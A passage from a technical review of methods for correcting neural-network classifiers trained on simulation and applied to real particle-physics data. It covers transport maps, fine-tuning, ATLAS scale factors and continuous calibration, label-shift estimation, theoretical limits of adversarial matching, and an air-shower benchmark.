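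For the tagger in *Mind the Gap*, this approach would need ten maps and ten control regions. The region with a lepton, described earlier, could supply top jets. There is no comparable supply of Higgs jets, and certainly nothing near the 8 million jets used for the ordinary-jet map. Even the class of ordinary jets combines quark jets and gluon jets. If the simulation gets their proportions wrong, the map can compensate by making some quark jets look like gluon jets. That correction would be wrong for an analysis with a different mixture.

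### Adapting the network to the data instead

*Towards Mitigating Systematics in Large-Scale Surveys* (Hassan, Andrianomena and Wandelt, 2025) instead keeps the simulated representations fixed and changes how the network processes real examples. The method uses two copies of a trained network. The first stays frozen and processes simulated examples. The second processes unlabelled real examples, and training adjusts its weights until its representations are distributed like those of the first. Training minimizes an optimal transport loss between the two sets of representations, taken from all layers of the network.

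This changes the answers for real examples, so it can make them more accurate. In the one-feature example, the second copy would learn to add 0.3 to every real value. The cut at 1 would then be best for the data, and the simulated efficiencies would also be right. But a bad alignment affects the measured result for every real example, whereas a bad map affects only the prediction.

Hassan and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. Their network recognised 98.5% of the original images but only about 50% after they added random noise to every pixel. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, although they describe the 50% as the level of random guessing. With the full set of noisy images, one training step raised the accuracy to about 80%. With only 32 noisy images, a similar improvement took about 40 steps.

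Hassan and colleagues also tried minimising the squared difference between the representations of paired images. This works if each noisy image is paired with its own clean version, but real observations have no such counterpart in the simulation. With random pairs, the loss can force the representation of a noisy 3 to resemble that of a clean 7. Optimal transport instead pairs images whose representations are similar, so it also worked without known pairs.

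The second test used simulated maps of hydrogen gas in the universe. A network had to estimate the density of matter from each map, and Hassan and colleagues again added random noise to represent real observations. They measured performance with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

| Noisy maps used for alignment | R² before | R² after | Training steps |
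|---|---|---|---|
| Many, paired with their clean versions | −5.3 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Many, unpaired | −5.3 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Few, unpaired | −5.3 | 0.86 | 50 |

On maps without noise, R² was 0.92, so the method recovered most of the lost performance. Hassan and colleagues suggest that the smaller sample did better than the larger unpaired one because its representations varied less. But the difference is small, and they ran the experiments with fixed random seeds, so it may be due to chance.

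The correction needed impressively few unlabelled images, but the shift was an easy one. The noise had the same known strength in every pixel, so anyone could have added it to the simulated maps and trained the network on those. The method is meant for errors that nobody can simulate, and the experiments didn't include any. The clean and noisy maps also covered the same range of matter densities, whereas real observations come from one universe, whose unknown matter density the network has to find. Hassan and colleagues plan to test more realistic noise.

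An earlier study, *Towards cosmological inference on unlabeled out-of-distribution HI observational data* (2024), also started the second network from the weights of the first. It tried both optimal transport and an adversary to align the representations.

A few labelled real examples can help guide the matching. *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* (Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues, 2025) proposes RoPE, a method for estimating the physical parameters behind an observation. It combines a small set of real observations whose true parameters are known with optimal transport between the representations of real and simulated data. According to *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2025), RoPE needs a batch of new observations before it can make predictions. Once trained, a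 transport map like the one in *Mind the Gap* can instead move one example at a time.

### Fine-tuning on labelled target examples

If there are enough labelled examples from the target, researchers can fine-tune the network by continuing to train it on them. They can update all the weights, or freeze the early layers and train only the later ones. Freezing leaves fewer weights to learn, which should help when examples are scarce, but it assumes that the early layers still extract the right information.

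*Transfer Learning Across Fast- and Full-Simulation Domains in High-Energy Physics* (Schott and Flek, 2026) tested both options on three tasks. A small network separated pairs of top quarks from pairs of W bosons. A graph network, which connects neighbouring particles in a jet, separated quark jets from gluon jets. A transformer estimated the missing transverse energy, an imbalance in the measured momenta that reveals invisible particles such as neutrinos.

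Schott and Flek first trained each network on a fast, simplified simulation of the ATLAS detector, then fine-tuned it for two targets. The first was a fast simulation of the CMS detector, which differed mainly in the detector's resolution and the number of simultaneous collisions. The second, a full simulation of ATLAS, was a much larger shift. It models in detail how particles pass through the detector, and it used different programs to generate most of the collisions. The table compares networks whose early layers were frozen during fine-tuning to networks trained from scratch on the target.

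| Task | Small shift (fast CMS simulation) | Large shift (full ATLAS simulation) |
|---|---|---|
| Top pairs or W pairs | Frozen layers helped, especially with few examples | Frozen layers hurt |
| Quark or gluon jets | Frozen layers helped with very few examples, but not with many | Frozen layers hurt |
| Missing transverse energy | Frozen layers hurt | Frozen layers helped |

Schott and Flek conclude that freezing is useful for small shifts and harmful for large ones. Their results support this for the two classifiers but show the reverse for the missing-energy task. Pretraining helped more with the larger shift. They suggest this may be because a network can learn a small change in the detector quickly from scratch but benefits from a good starting point when the target is harder. They leave the question to future work.

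Updating all the weights was more reliable. For both classifiers, fine-tuned networks matched networks trained from scratch with about half as many target examples. For missing energy, they needed about half as many with the large shift and 70% as many with the small one.

The failure of frozen layers doesn't necessarily count against transport maps, because the two methods have different aims. If the early layers discard information that the target task needs, neither later layers nor a map can recover it, so the classifier will perform worse than it could. But a map only has to predict that performance correctly, which it can do even for a poor classifier.

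Schott and Flek also trained the quark–gluon and missing-energy networks from the start on equal numbers of fully simulated ATLAS and CMS collisions, then tested them on ATLAS simulation. The quark–gluon network reached an AUC of 0.67 with 5,000 mixed examples, compared with 0.65 with 2,500 ATLAS examples alone and 0.67 with 5,000 ATLAS examples. The CMS examples therefore helped, although the uncertainties of 0.01 make it hard to say how much. In the missing-energy task, adding CMS examples also reduced the error, but by slightly less than adding the same number of ATLAS examples.

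All the targets in this study were simulations, so every example had a label. Fine-tuning suits cases like this, where an accurate simulation exists but takes too much computation to run for every training example. For real collisions, physicists would have to take the labels from control regions, where some labels are wrong and the jets may differ from those in the final analysis. Fine-tuning also changes the scores of all examples, so physicists would have to remeasure the network's efficiencies in data.

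## How can the classifier's outputs be corrected?

Output corrections need only the scores that a trained classifier gives to simulated and real examples, not its inputs, weights or inner layers. A jet tagger usually returns one to ten scores, so a control region of ordinary size can constrain the correction well. According to Greif, virtually every ATLAS and CMS analysis that relies on jet tagging corrects the tagger's outputs with scale factors.

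### Scale factors

To find a scale factor, physicists measure the tagger's efficiency in a control region and divide it by the simulated efficiency. They first have to allow for the background in the control region. If a fraction f of the sample is signal, and the tagger accepts a fraction ε_s of the signal and ε_b of the background, it accepts

a = f ε_s + (1 − f) ε_b

of all the jets. Physicists can count a, so they solve for ε_s. Suppose that 90% of the jets are bottom jets and that the tagger accepts 62% of the sample and 2% of the background. Then ε_s = (0.62 − 0.1 × 0.02)/0.9 = 68.7%. If the simulated efficiency is 70%, the scale factor is 0.98.

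In practice, physicists use a likelihood fit in bins of jet momentum. ATLAS's conventional fit for bottom jets also determines f, using a second selection with more background.

When particles are produced in pairs, one can be used to identify the event and the other to test the classifier. This method is called *tag and probe*. CMS uses it for taus from Z decays, and *Modern jet flavour tagging in hadronic Z decays with archived ALEPH data* describes a similar procedure for jets. A Z boson that decays into quarks produces a quark and an antiquark of the same type, so if one jet's scores pass a strict cut for a given type, the other jet is probably of that type too.

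Physicists then weight each simulated jet that passes the cut by the scale factor, SF. Jets that fail get the weight (1 − SF × ε_sim)/(1 − ε_sim), where ε_sim is the simulated efficiency, so that the expected total stays the same. In the one-feature example, signal jets above the cut get a weight of 0.90 and those below it get 1.52.

At ATLAS, scale factors for bottom jets usually differ from 1 by less than 5%, according to *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps*. The corrections can reach 20% for charm jets and 50% for light jets. Light jets are harder to simulate because their scores depend on details such as particles that decay in flight, photons that convert into electron pairs, and collisions with detector material.

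Each scale factor is valid for only one cut. The table shows the signal efficiency in the one-feature example, where real values are 0.3 lower than simulated ones.

| Accept values above | Signal kept in simulation | Signal kept in data | Scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 95.5% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.76 |

It is also valid for only one definition of the score. ATLAS taggers return three probabilities, p_b, p_c and p_light, which physicists combine into

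D_b = ln [p_b / (f_c p_c + (1 − f_c) p_light)].

The constant f_c sets how strongly the score penalises jets that look like charm jets. *ATLAS b-jet identification performance and efficiency measurement with tt̄ events* (2019) uses 0.08, while the 2025 calibration uses 0.018 for a newer tagger. Changing f_c changes which jets pass, so analysts who choose another value need a new set of scale factors.

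The number of measurements grows quickly. DeepTau has eight standard cuts against jets, eight against electrons and four against muons. These give 256 possible combinations, and the CMS Collaboration measures scale factors only for the most used ones. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions* (2025) reports scale factors for every standard cut on seven different scores, using three measurement methods whose results agree within their uncertainties.

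ATLAS can also calibrate several cuts together. Its four standard cuts, which keep 85%, 77%, 70% and 60% of bottom jets, divide the range of D_b into five bins, each with its own scale factor. An analysis can then use the bin as an input, but not the exact score.

### The ATLAS continuous correction

The 2025 ATLAS calibration replaces these separate factors with one optimal transport map that corrects all three probabilities, and therefore any score or cut that physicists build from them. The calibration uses the DL1r tagger and the full data set from 2015 to 2018, 140 inverse femtobarns (a unit for the number of collisions).

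ATLAS selected events with one electron, one muon and exactly two jets. Most of these come from pairs of top quarks, each of which decays into a bottom quark, a lepton and a neutrino. ATLAS also paired each jet with a lepton and required the combined mass of each pair to be below 175 GeV, as expected if the jet and lepton came from the same top quark. This removes many events in which one of the jets came from something else.

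A map that moves points freely could push a probability below 0 or above 1. ATLAS therefore converts each probability p into its *logit*, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. After moving the three logits, it converts them back to probabilities and rescales these to add up to 1.

The map depends on the jet's momentum, so training needs simulated and real jets with the same momentum distribution. The simulation is known to get this distribution slightly wrong for top-quark pairs. ATLAS therefore trained normalising flows to generate simulated scores at any given momentum, then drew the momenta from the data.

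#### Background jets and uncertainties

The sample still contains some light and charm jets, whose simulated scores disagree strongly with data. If ATLAS had ignored this, the map would have moved bottom jets to make up for errors in the background. ATLAS therefore derived a separate map for background jets from events in which a Z boson decays into two electrons or two muons, since the jets in these events are mostly light. It applied this map to the background in the top-quark sample and kept the background fixed while it trained the map for bottom jets.

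At low momentum and high p_b, the simulation sometimes predicted more bottom jets than there were real jets of all kinds, which the background map could not fix by moving background jets. ATLAS assumed that all real jets in these regions were bottom jets and left them out. This is crude, but other uncertainties dominate there.

ATLAS estimated uncertainties by deriving many alternative maps. For the statistical uncertainty, it resampled the data 33 times and trained a new map each time. It derived other maps from simulations with different amounts of radiation, a different parton-shower program or different jet energies, which change the predicted fraction of bottom jets. ATLAS also compared the bottom-jet maps with and without the background correction and took the full difference as an uncertainty. Physicists who use the calibration can repeat their analysis with each map and see how much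 the result changes.

#### Results

The average change in each logit was at most about 0.1 for momenta between 30 and 100 GeV, but reached 0.5 to 0.75 at lower and higher momenta. For a jet with p_b = 0.90, lowering the logit by 0.1 reduces p_b to 0.89, and lowering it by 0.75 reduces p_b to 0.81, before rescaling. On average, the map lowered the bottom logit and raised the other two at every momentum, so the tagger is less certain about real bottom jets than about simulated ones.

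After the correction, the fraction of jets that pass each of the four standard cuts agreed with the data within the uncertainties. The efficiency for bottom jets, which ATLAS calculated by subtracting the expected background, also agreed.

A more demanding test used the selection from a search for Higgs bosons that decay into charm quarks. That search discards jets that pass the 70% bottom cut and sorts the rest into three categories using a charm score, which has the same form as D_b but with bottom and charm swapped. About 10% of bottom jets fall in the tight charm category, 5% in the loose one and 15% in neither. The same map corrected all three fractions, whereas scale factors for D_b do not provide corrections for them.

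These tests use the same top-quark sample from which ATLAS derived the map, so they don't show that the map works for bottom jets from other processes. The charm test also concerns only bottom jets that look like charm jets. The efficiency for real charm jets would need a separate map.

The new calibration is about as precise as conventional scale factors. Its statistical uncertainty is smaller because the map must vary smoothly with momentum and score, while bins can fluctuate independently. But the simulation of top-quark pairs contributes more uncertainty because the new method cannot yet fit the jet fractions.

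### How far apart are two sets of probabilities?

Kim and Yang object to using three separate logits. Three probabilities that add up to 1 have only two degrees of freedom, because any two determine the third. Their logits therefore lie on a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space, and a network that moves points in all three dimensions can push them off that surface.

For example, if a jet has probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a map lowers only the first logit, by 0.5, the probabilities become 0.71, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.91. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11, so the last two change even though the map didn't move them. The jet has then moved a different distance from the one that training minimised.

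Kim and Yang propose a distance based on ratios, because physicists mostly use ratios of the probabilities. For three classes, the squared *Aitchison distance* is

d² = ⅓ [(Δ ln(p_b/p_c))² + (Δ ln(p_b/p_light))² + (Δ ln(p_c/p_light))²],

where Δ means the difference between the two sets of probabilities. They illustrate it with two changes, listing the probabilities in the order bottom, charm, light:

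| Before | After | Squared distance in raw probabilities | Aitchison distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.0008 | 0.98 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.98 |

In both cases, the ratio of charm to light probability falls from 2 to ½, so a score that separates charm from light changes by the same amount. But the squared distance between the raw probabilities before and after the change differs by a factor of 100 between the two cases. Choosing a map to minimise this distance would therefore put almost no penalty on changes to the small probabilities of a confidently tagged jet.

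However, ATLAS uses logits rather than raw probabilities. With logits, the two squared distances are 1.0 and 1.9, so most of the discrepancy is gone. ATLAS's good closure also suggests that few jets moved far from the surface, and Kim and Yang don't test the two choices against each other. Their argument is still a good reason to prefer log-ratios, which need one fewer dimension and cannot produce probabilities that don't sum to one.

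In practice, they use two coordinates,

z₁ = ln(p_b/p_c)/√2 and z₂ = √(2/3) ln(√(p_b p_c)/p_light),

for which the ordinary straight-line distance equals the Aitchison distance. Multiplying p_c by a constant κ, as physicists do when they want to penalise charm more or less, shifts every jet by the same amount in these coordinates. The distances between jets stay the same, so the optimal map doesn't depend on this choice.

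### Learning the scores of each class from mixed samples

To train their separate maps, Kim and Yang need the score distribution of each class, but control regions contain mixtures. They therefore try to extract these distributions from three regions, one rich in bottom jets, one in charm jets and one in light jets. In region r, the observed distribution is

p_r(z) = π_{r,b} q_b(z) + π_{r,c} q_c(z) + π_{r,light} q_light(z),

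where π_{r,k} is the fraction of class k in the region and q_k is its score distribution, which they assume is the same in all three regions. A normalising flow represents each q_k. Kim and Yang first train the flows on labelled simulation, then fit them to unlabelled data with *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which repeats two steps:

1. For each jet, calculate the probability that it belongs to each class, π_{r,k} q_k(z) divided by the sum of these products over all classes.
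2. Update the fractions and retrain the flows, counting each jet towards each class according to these probabilities.

Suppose a region contains 90% bottom, 4% charm and 6% light jets. One jet in it has scores that are five times as common among charm jets as among bottom jets, and ten times as common among light jets as among bottom jets. Multiplying each type's share of the region by the relative frequency of the scores gives the ratio 0.9 : 0.2 : 0.6, so the jet counts as 53% bottom, 12% charm and 35% light.

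The data don't determine both the fractions and the distributions. Each of the three observed distributions is a combination of the same three unknown class distributions. Someone who assumes slightly wrong fractions can still solve for class distributions that reproduce the data perfectly, as long as none of them becomes negative. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the fractions are right.

Such an error distorts the extracted distribution most at scores that are much more common in the wrong class. If the fit overestimates the light fraction in the bottom-rich region by 0.02, it subtracts too many light jets. The extracted bottom distribution is then about 0.02 × (10 − 1) = 18% too low at scores that are ten times as common among light jets as among bottom jets, but only 2% too high at scores that light jets almost never get.

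Kim and Yang limit the problem by penalising fractions that are far from their expected values. They also calculate how much a small error in the fractions grows as the two steps repeat. One combination of the six free fractions, two per region, was much less stable than the others. For unstable combinations, they take the uncertainty from the width of the penalty instead of from the fit. They conclude that the method cannot measure fractions and distributions at the same time, and that physicists need a reliable estimate of the fractions beforehand.

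They tested the method on simulated jets. To imitate real data, they added random errors to some track measurements and deleted others at random. The regions were 86% to 90% pure. The true fractions were within about one standard deviation of the fitted ones, and the extracted distributions mostly agreed with the true ones. This agreement is partly a result of the setup, because the starting fractions were at most 20% off while the penalty allowed for errors of about 30%.

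The new mixture they tested the maps on contained equal numbers of bottom, charm and light jets. Agreement improved substantially for three kinds of score that they hadn't used in training: bottom against charm, charm against light, and both against light. The remaining differences were mostly within the uncertainties.

### Correcting for different class proportions

The data determine the class fractions if the score distribution of each class is known. Under label shift, the simulation provides these distributions because it describes each class correctly.

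When the new proportions are known, correcting the outputs is simple. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula

p_new(k|x) = (π_k/ρ_k) p_old(k|x) / Σ_j (π_j/ρ_j) p_old(j|x),

where ρ_k is the proportion of class k in training and π_k is its proportion in the target. In the label-shift version of the one-feature example, where the signal fraction falls from 50% to 10%, the formula turns a score of 0.5 into 0.1. The corrected score reaches 0.5 at a feature value of 2.10, so this becomes the best cut for classifying as many target examples correctly as possible. It classifies 93.0% correctly, compared with 84.1% for the old cut at 1.

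#### Estimating the proportions from the scores

Usually the new proportions are unknown. The simplest way to estimate them uses the same equation as a scale factor but solves it for f instead of ε_s. The classifier accepts 84.1% of signal and 15.9% of background. If it accepts 22.7% of the target examples, then

0.227 = 0.841 f + 0.159 (1 − f), so f = (0.227 − 0.159)/(0.841 − 0.159) = 0.10.

The signal fraction is 10%, less than half the fraction that the classifier accepts. With more than two classes, each predicted class has one such equation, and the efficiencies form a *confusion matrix*, which gives the probability of each prediction for each true class. Solving the equations means inverting this matrix.

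*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proved that the estimated class proportions approach the true ones as the samples grow. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, and its scores don't have to be probabilities. But its confusion matrix has to be invertible, and it isn't if the classifier can't tell two classes apart.

A weak classifier makes the estimate less precise, because the equation then divides by a small difference between the efficiencies. With 10,000 target examples, the classifier above measures the signal fraction as 10.0% with a statistical error of 0.6 percentage points. A classifier that accepts 55% of signal and 45% of background would have an error of 5 percentage points. For rare classes, random errors can produce negative proportions. Lipton and colleagues set these to zero before retraining a classifier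 with the estimated proportions.

Saerens and colleagues proposed a second method, which uses the scores themselves instead of only counting how many examples pass a cut. It is a simpler version of the EM procedure above that holds the class distributions fixed. It starts with the training proportions, corrects every score with the formula, and takes the average corrected score for each class as that class's new proportion. It repeats the correction and averaging until the proportions stop changing. In the one-feature example, the first round lowers the estimated signal fraction from 50% to 28%, and further rounds bring it to 10%.

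They compared the two methods on three medical data sets. They trained networks on equal numbers of cases from two classes, then applied them to samples in which one class made up 20%. The last four columns show the percentage of cases classified correctly.

| Data set | Proportion from EM | Proportion from confusion matrix | No correction | EM | Confusion matrix | True proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
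| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 79.1% |

EM gave better estimates for two of the three data sets, and both methods recovered most of the accuracy that the true proportions would give. But the comparison may understate how well the confusion matrix method works, because Saerens and colleagues calculated the matrix on the training examples, which a network usually classifies more accurately than new ones. If the classifier in the one-feature example appeared to accept 90% of signal and 10% of background, the estimated signal fraction would be 16% instead of 10%. Lipton and colleagues avoid this by calculating the matrix on examples that the classifier didn't train on.

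*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes these as the two leading approaches that work with any trained classifier, but notes that EM is only guaranteed to find the right proportions if the scores are fully calibrated, meaning they are correct probabilities for the training population. Neural networks are often overconfident. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the network's raw outputs by one constant. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that this can leave the average prediction for a class different from its true proportion, so it recommends using a calibration method that also corrects this bias before applying EM.

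Both methods fail if the simulation describes the classes wrongly. Suppose the target contains 10% signal and both classes are shifted down by 0.3 relative to the simulation. The classifier then accepts only 16.3% of the target examples, and solving the equation with the simulated efficiencies gives a signal fraction of 0.6%. Multiplying these efficiencies by scale factors of 0.90 for signal and 0.61 for background brings the estimate back to 10%. Physicists therefore need to correct the efficiencies before they estimate the proportions, and the scale factors have to come from a control region whose composition they know independently.

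### Information that the scores no longer contain

An output correction gives the same result for all examples with the same scores, even if their representations in the network's inner layers differ. It therefore cannot recover information that the head has discarded.

In the earlier example with two independent features, the network that used only one feature separated real signal from background less well than the network that used both. Correcting the first network's score cannot close this gap, because that score contains no information about the other feature.

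The same limit applies to new uses of a tagger. DL1r puts quark jets and gluon jets in the same light class. A quark jet and a gluon jet can have different representations but the same three probabilities, and then neither the ATLAS map nor one based on log-ratios can separate them. To separate them, physicists have to train a new head on the representation, and a correction of the old scores doesn't apply to the new head's score. A map that acts before the head, like the one Algren and colleagues trained, could also correct the new score.

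## When does matching the distributions produce wrong predictions?

Most corrections to inputs, representations and outputs aim to give simulated and real examples the same distribution. But real examples usually have no labels, so nobody can check the match separately for each class. A correction can therefore match the two samples perfectly and still make the predictions wrong.

### An upper limit on the target error

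Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a version of the theorem that motivates adversarial training. For any classifier *h* that separates two classes,

target error of *h* ≤ source error of *h* + D + β,

plus a term that shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow. To define D, take any two classifiers of the allowed kind. They disagree on some fraction of the source and some fraction of the target, and D is the largest possible difference between these two fractions. As before, β is the smallest combined error of a single classifier on both samples.

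The proof takes three steps. Let *h\** be the classifier that reaches β.

1. Wherever *h* is wrong on the target, either *h\** is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of *h* is therefore at most the target error of *h\** plus the fraction of the target on which they disagree.
2. By the definition of D, they disagree on the target at most D more often than on the source.
3. Wherever they disagree on the source, at least one of them is wrong, so this fraction is at most the sum of their source errors.

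Adding these up gives the theorem, because the two errors of *h\** sum to β.

Researchers can estimate D with a discriminator but cannot measure β without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues note that if β is large, we cannot hope to find a good target classifier by training only on the source.

It is often reasonable to assume that β is small for the original features, but adversarial training changes the representation, and β changes with it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one feature *x*. Source values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. Target values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. A classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 positive makes no mistakes on either sample, so β is 0.

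Now suppose that the network computes *z* = *x* + 1 for negative *x* and *z* = *x* − 1 for positive *x*. Both samples then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, and no discriminator can tell them apart. But the examples of the positive class are in the upper half of this range in the source and in the lower half in the target. The head's prediction for any given *z* is therefore right for one sample and wrong for the other, so its error rates on the two samples always add up to 1, and a head that is perfect on the source gets every target example wrong.

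The training losses do not reveal this failure. If the network computed z = 2 − *x* for positive *x*, the samples would match equally well and the head would be equally accurate on the source, but it would also be perfect on the target. Only target labels could show which solution the training had found.

Matching can also discard information needed only to classify the target data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that a representation may suit the source better than the target. Suppose that either of two features identifies the class in simulation, but only the second does in real data. If only the second feature's overall distribution differs between simulation and real data, adversarial training pushes the network to drop that feature. The error on simulation stays at zero, but the network has lost the only feature that works on real data.

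### When the class proportions differ

In these examples, matching could have worked if training had found a better representation. But if the class proportions differ between the two samples, no perfectly matched representation can give accurate predictions on both.

Suppose half of the source examples are positive but only 10% of the target examples are. If the representations match perfectly, the head predicts "positive" for the same fraction *q* of both samples. A classifier that predicts "positive" for a fraction *q* of a sample, when the true fraction is *p*, must be wrong on at least |p − q| of the examples. Hence

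source error + target error ≥ |0.5 − q| + |q − 0.1| ≥ 0.4.

A head that makes no mistakes on the source has q = 0.5, so it is wrong on at least 40% of the target.

The same argument covers imperfect matching. Suppose the best possible discriminator is right a fraction A of the time when it receives equal numbers of source and target examples. The two prediction rates can then differ by at most 2A − 1, and the two errors must add up to at least 0.4 − (2A − 1). So if a network classifies both samples perfectly, the best discriminator must be right at least 70% of the time.

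Zhao and colleagues prove a general version,

source error + target error ≥ ½ (J_Y − J_Z)²,

which holds if J_Y is at least as large as J_Z. These are the square roots of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between source and target, calculated for the class proportions (J_Y) and for the representations (J_Z). With perfect matching and the proportions above, this gives only 0.07, much less than the 0.4 from the simple argument. Zhao and colleagues also show that processing source and target with two different networks doesn't avoid the limit.

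*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which match representations while minimising the source error are "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ. This seems too harsh for small differences. If 50% of examples are positive in one domain and 48% in the other, the source and target errors must add up to at least 2%, which may be much less than the improvement from adaptation.

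Zhao and colleagues tested for the effect on three collections of digit images with different proportions of each digit. They used gradient reversal for four combinations of source and target. In each case, target accuracy peaked in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving. This is consistent with the theorem, but the collections also differ in appearance, so the network may also have matched some digits to the wrong ones.

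### The same problem with maps and weights

A transport map learned without class labels has the same problem as the image translator that had to remove objects from images labelled as containing them. Suppose signal and background form two clusters far apart. Each cluster looks the same in simulation and data, but signal makes up 50% of the simulation and 10% of the data. The right correction leaves every event where it is, but a map that achieves closure has to move 80% of the signal into the background cluster, and those events keep their signal labels.

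A cut between the clusters accepts all real signal, but the corrected simulation predicts that it accepts only 20%. If 1,000 of 10,000 real events are signal, a physicist who divides the 1,000 accepted events by 20% estimates 5,000 signal events. The correction has replaced the true signal fraction of 10% with the simulation's 50%.

Reweighting works in this case because every simulated signal event gets a weight of 0.2 and every background event a weight of 1.8, which leaves the shape of each cluster unchanged. It fails when the classes overlap, because signal events that resemble background then get larger weights than other signal events. In the label-shift version of the one-feature example, where the true signal efficiency is 84%, weights derived without labels lower the predicted efficiency to 62%, and the optimal transport map lowers it to 44%.

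Physicists can prevent this by matching the simulation's class proportions to those in the data before they derive the correction, as CMS did for its displaced-jet tagger, or by learning a separate map for each class. Both approaches need independent knowledge of how much of each class the data contain.

### An air-shower benchmark

Kharuk studied these effects with a simplified simulation of air showers. The network estimates the cosmic ray's energy, which is continuous, so the energy spectrum (the distribution of energies) takes the place of the class proportions. Experiments are often designed to measure this spectrum.

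The simulated detector has nine stations in a square grid, 1.5 km apart. Each station records a pulse as the shower arrives. Energies cover a factor of ten, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. Training uses three samples:

- 40,000 labelled showers, with equal numbers at all energies, teach the network to estimate energy.
- 30,000 more showers from the same simulation go to the adversary. Their spectrum is the physicist's guess at the real one.
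- 30,000 unlabelled showers from a modified simulation stand in for real data, and the adversary compares them with the second sample.

Kharuk measured the error in the predicted spectrum of the "real" showers as its earth mover's distance from the true spectrum. A distance of 0.05 corresponds to about 12% in energy. Without any mismatch, the network reaches 0.003. All results are averages over five training runs.

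| What differs | Spectrum error without adaptation | Spectrum error with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse shape | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| How fast the signal falls with distance | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Energy spectrum only | 0.003 | 0.009 |

In the first test, real pulses have a sharper peak than simulated ones but the same total signal. Only the total is informative about the energy in both samples. A network trained on simulation alone may use the height or width of the pulse instead, because these predict the energy equally well in simulation. Adversarial training penalises such features, and the average error for a single shower fell from 0.054 to 0.008.

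In the second test, the simulation gets the physics wrong. The signal S at a distance *r* from the shower's axis follows

log S = log S₀(E) − k log(r/r₀),

where E is the energy and r₀ is 800 metres. The simulation uses k = 3, but real showers have k = 3 + 0.5E, so their signal falls faster at high energies. One station cannot distinguish a change in energy from a change in *k*. Nine stations at different distances can, because they trace out a straight line whose height at r₀ gives the energy and whose slope gives *k*. Before adaptation, the network's estimates rose only 0.49 times as fast as the true energies. Afterwards they rose 0.97 times as fast, which suggests that the network had learned to allow for the slope.

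In the third test, only the spectrum differed, with an average energy of 0.40 in the physicist's guess and 0.29 in the real sample. Without adaptation, the network was already as accurate as possible. The adversary could use only the difference in spectrum, so training shifted the predicted energies towards the guess. The damage was small because the labelled showers follow the same physics as the real ones, so the network could not distort its predictions for one without making errors on the other. When Kharuk tripled the strength of the adaptation, training collapsed and the predicted energies lost any relation to the true ones.

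### When the physics and the spectrum are both wrong

Real experiments rarely have only one of these problems. When Kharuk combined the wrong slope with the wrong spectrum, ordinary adversarial training didn't help at any strength. The lowest spectrum error was 0.14, compared with 0.143 without adaptation. The bias changed direction instead of disappearing, and the estimates now rose 1.22 times as fast as the true energies.

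The labelled showers no longer prevent this distortion. Real showers look different from simulated ones, so the network can change its estimates for real showers while remaining accurate on the simulation. The network in the earlier example could match positive examples to negative ones for the same reason.

Kharuk therefore gives the simulated showers weights in the adversary's loss, so that their spectrum matches the real one and only the difference in physics remains. The real spectrum is unknown, so the method estimates it from the network's own predictions:

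1. Train for one epoch with the current weights, which all start at 1.
2. Predict the energies of the simulated and real showers that the adversary compares, and sort them into ten bins.
3. In each bin, divide the fraction of real showers by the fraction of simulated ones, and limit the result to between 0.01 and 30.
4. Set the new weight to 0.3 times this ratio plus 0.7 times the old weight, which damps oscillations, and return to step 1.

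If a bin contains 10% of the real showers and 5% of the simulated ones, its ratio is 2. The showers used to train the network to estimate energy keep equal weights throughout. Earlier work, including *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, used similar weighting for classifiers. The procedure resembles the EM method for estimating class proportions, but EM relies on a correct simulation of each class. Here, the wrong physics in the simulation biases the predictions that determine the weights.

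Kharuk tested the method with three slopes, k = 3 + 0.5E, 3 + 0.2E and 3 − 0.2E, and with good and bad guesses of the spectrum.

| Physicist's guess of the spectrum | Spectrum error, ordinary adversary | Spectrum error, reweighted adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.008–0.030 | about 0.05 |
| Average energy too high by 0.3 | 0.09–0.29 | 0.03–0.09 |

The reweighted adversary does worse when the guess is correct, because its weights should all be 1 but fluctuate. It does better when the guess is far off, but how much better depends on the slope. With k = 3 + 0.5E, the network underestimates energies, and a guess that is too high partly compensates. With k = 3 − 0.2E, the network overestimates them. High-energy simulated showers then get larger weights, which reinforces the overestimate, and the spectrum error grows from 0.05 to 0.09 as the guess gets worse.

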